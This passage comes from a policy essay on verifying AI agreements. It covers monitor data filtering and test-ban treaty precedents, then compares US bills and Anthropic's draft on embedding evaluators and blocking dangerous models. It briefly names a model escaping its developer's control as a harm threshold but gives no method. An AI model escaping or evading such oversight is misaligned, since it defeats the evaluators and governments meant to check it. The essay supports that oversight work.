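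Daley asks for something similar, which he calls filterability. The host should be able to check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, and testers should try to extract secrets by asking many questions and combining the answers. He cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but says that whether this would work against a hostile government is "conjecture".

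These methods answer the objection as far as it concerns data handed to inspectors. They cannot stop a rival from combining a harmless answer with information from its own spies and satellites. But the rival already has that information without an agreement, so an agreement should be judged by how much the extra answer adds. If companies reported only when they started a run, the timing alone would reveal their plans. Reports on a fixed schedule, whether or not a run was under way, would reveal less.

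Engineering cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither figure came from seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Later opponents of a full ban argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on assumptions about geology and construction, which each side chose to suit its case.

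Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise object by citing every imaginable way of hiding a training run. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides test such claims against threats agreed in advance and publish how uncertain the results are. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out the monitoring system for the test-ban treaty. AI negotiators would need to work much faster, in short rounds of joint tests that could begin before any treaty talks. A panel would not persuade people who oppose the agreement for other reasons, but it would make it harder for them to keep inventing technical objections.

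### What American lawmakers would require at home

In late 2026, the United States was debating how much access its officials should have to AI companies. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would include safety requirements, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

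A fuller discussion draft followed within about two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would start after 18 months.

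Two other bills would leave the testing to independent organisations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. All three bills were still proposals on 4 December 2026, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor.

| Proposal | Who would examine the models | What the government could do |
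|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, limit the growth of capabilities and block models |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse approval for a release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom the companies may pay | Block models only above a high threshold of harm |

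Anthropic's draft bill suggests that at least one leading developer was willing to accept periodic assessments. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report it.

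The government could then block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that these conditions could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible policies it had advocated since June. The draft would give outsiders regular access, but most inspections produce doubts, and the government would have little room to act on them.

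Until a bill passes, much of the government's access depends on AI companies' cooperation. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has run the government's voluntary testing, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. In September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The coalition wanted mandatory, independent audits.

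The White House had also changed its position. Earlier in the year it had told Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. By December, Hashim and colleagues described the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. A White House body called the SI Force had given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

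Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them, including their source code. Officials could learn a great deal about a model this way, but it would not help them find an undeclared data center.

Evaluators working inside a company under the SAFE AI Act could see far more than the Soviet inspectors who watched a factory gate in Utah. But they would work for the American government, so their findings alone would not reassure China. The bill would also let the government limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". To enforce a limit on compute, for example, American officials would first need a reliable way to measure how much each company used, which could produce records that foreign inspectors would want.
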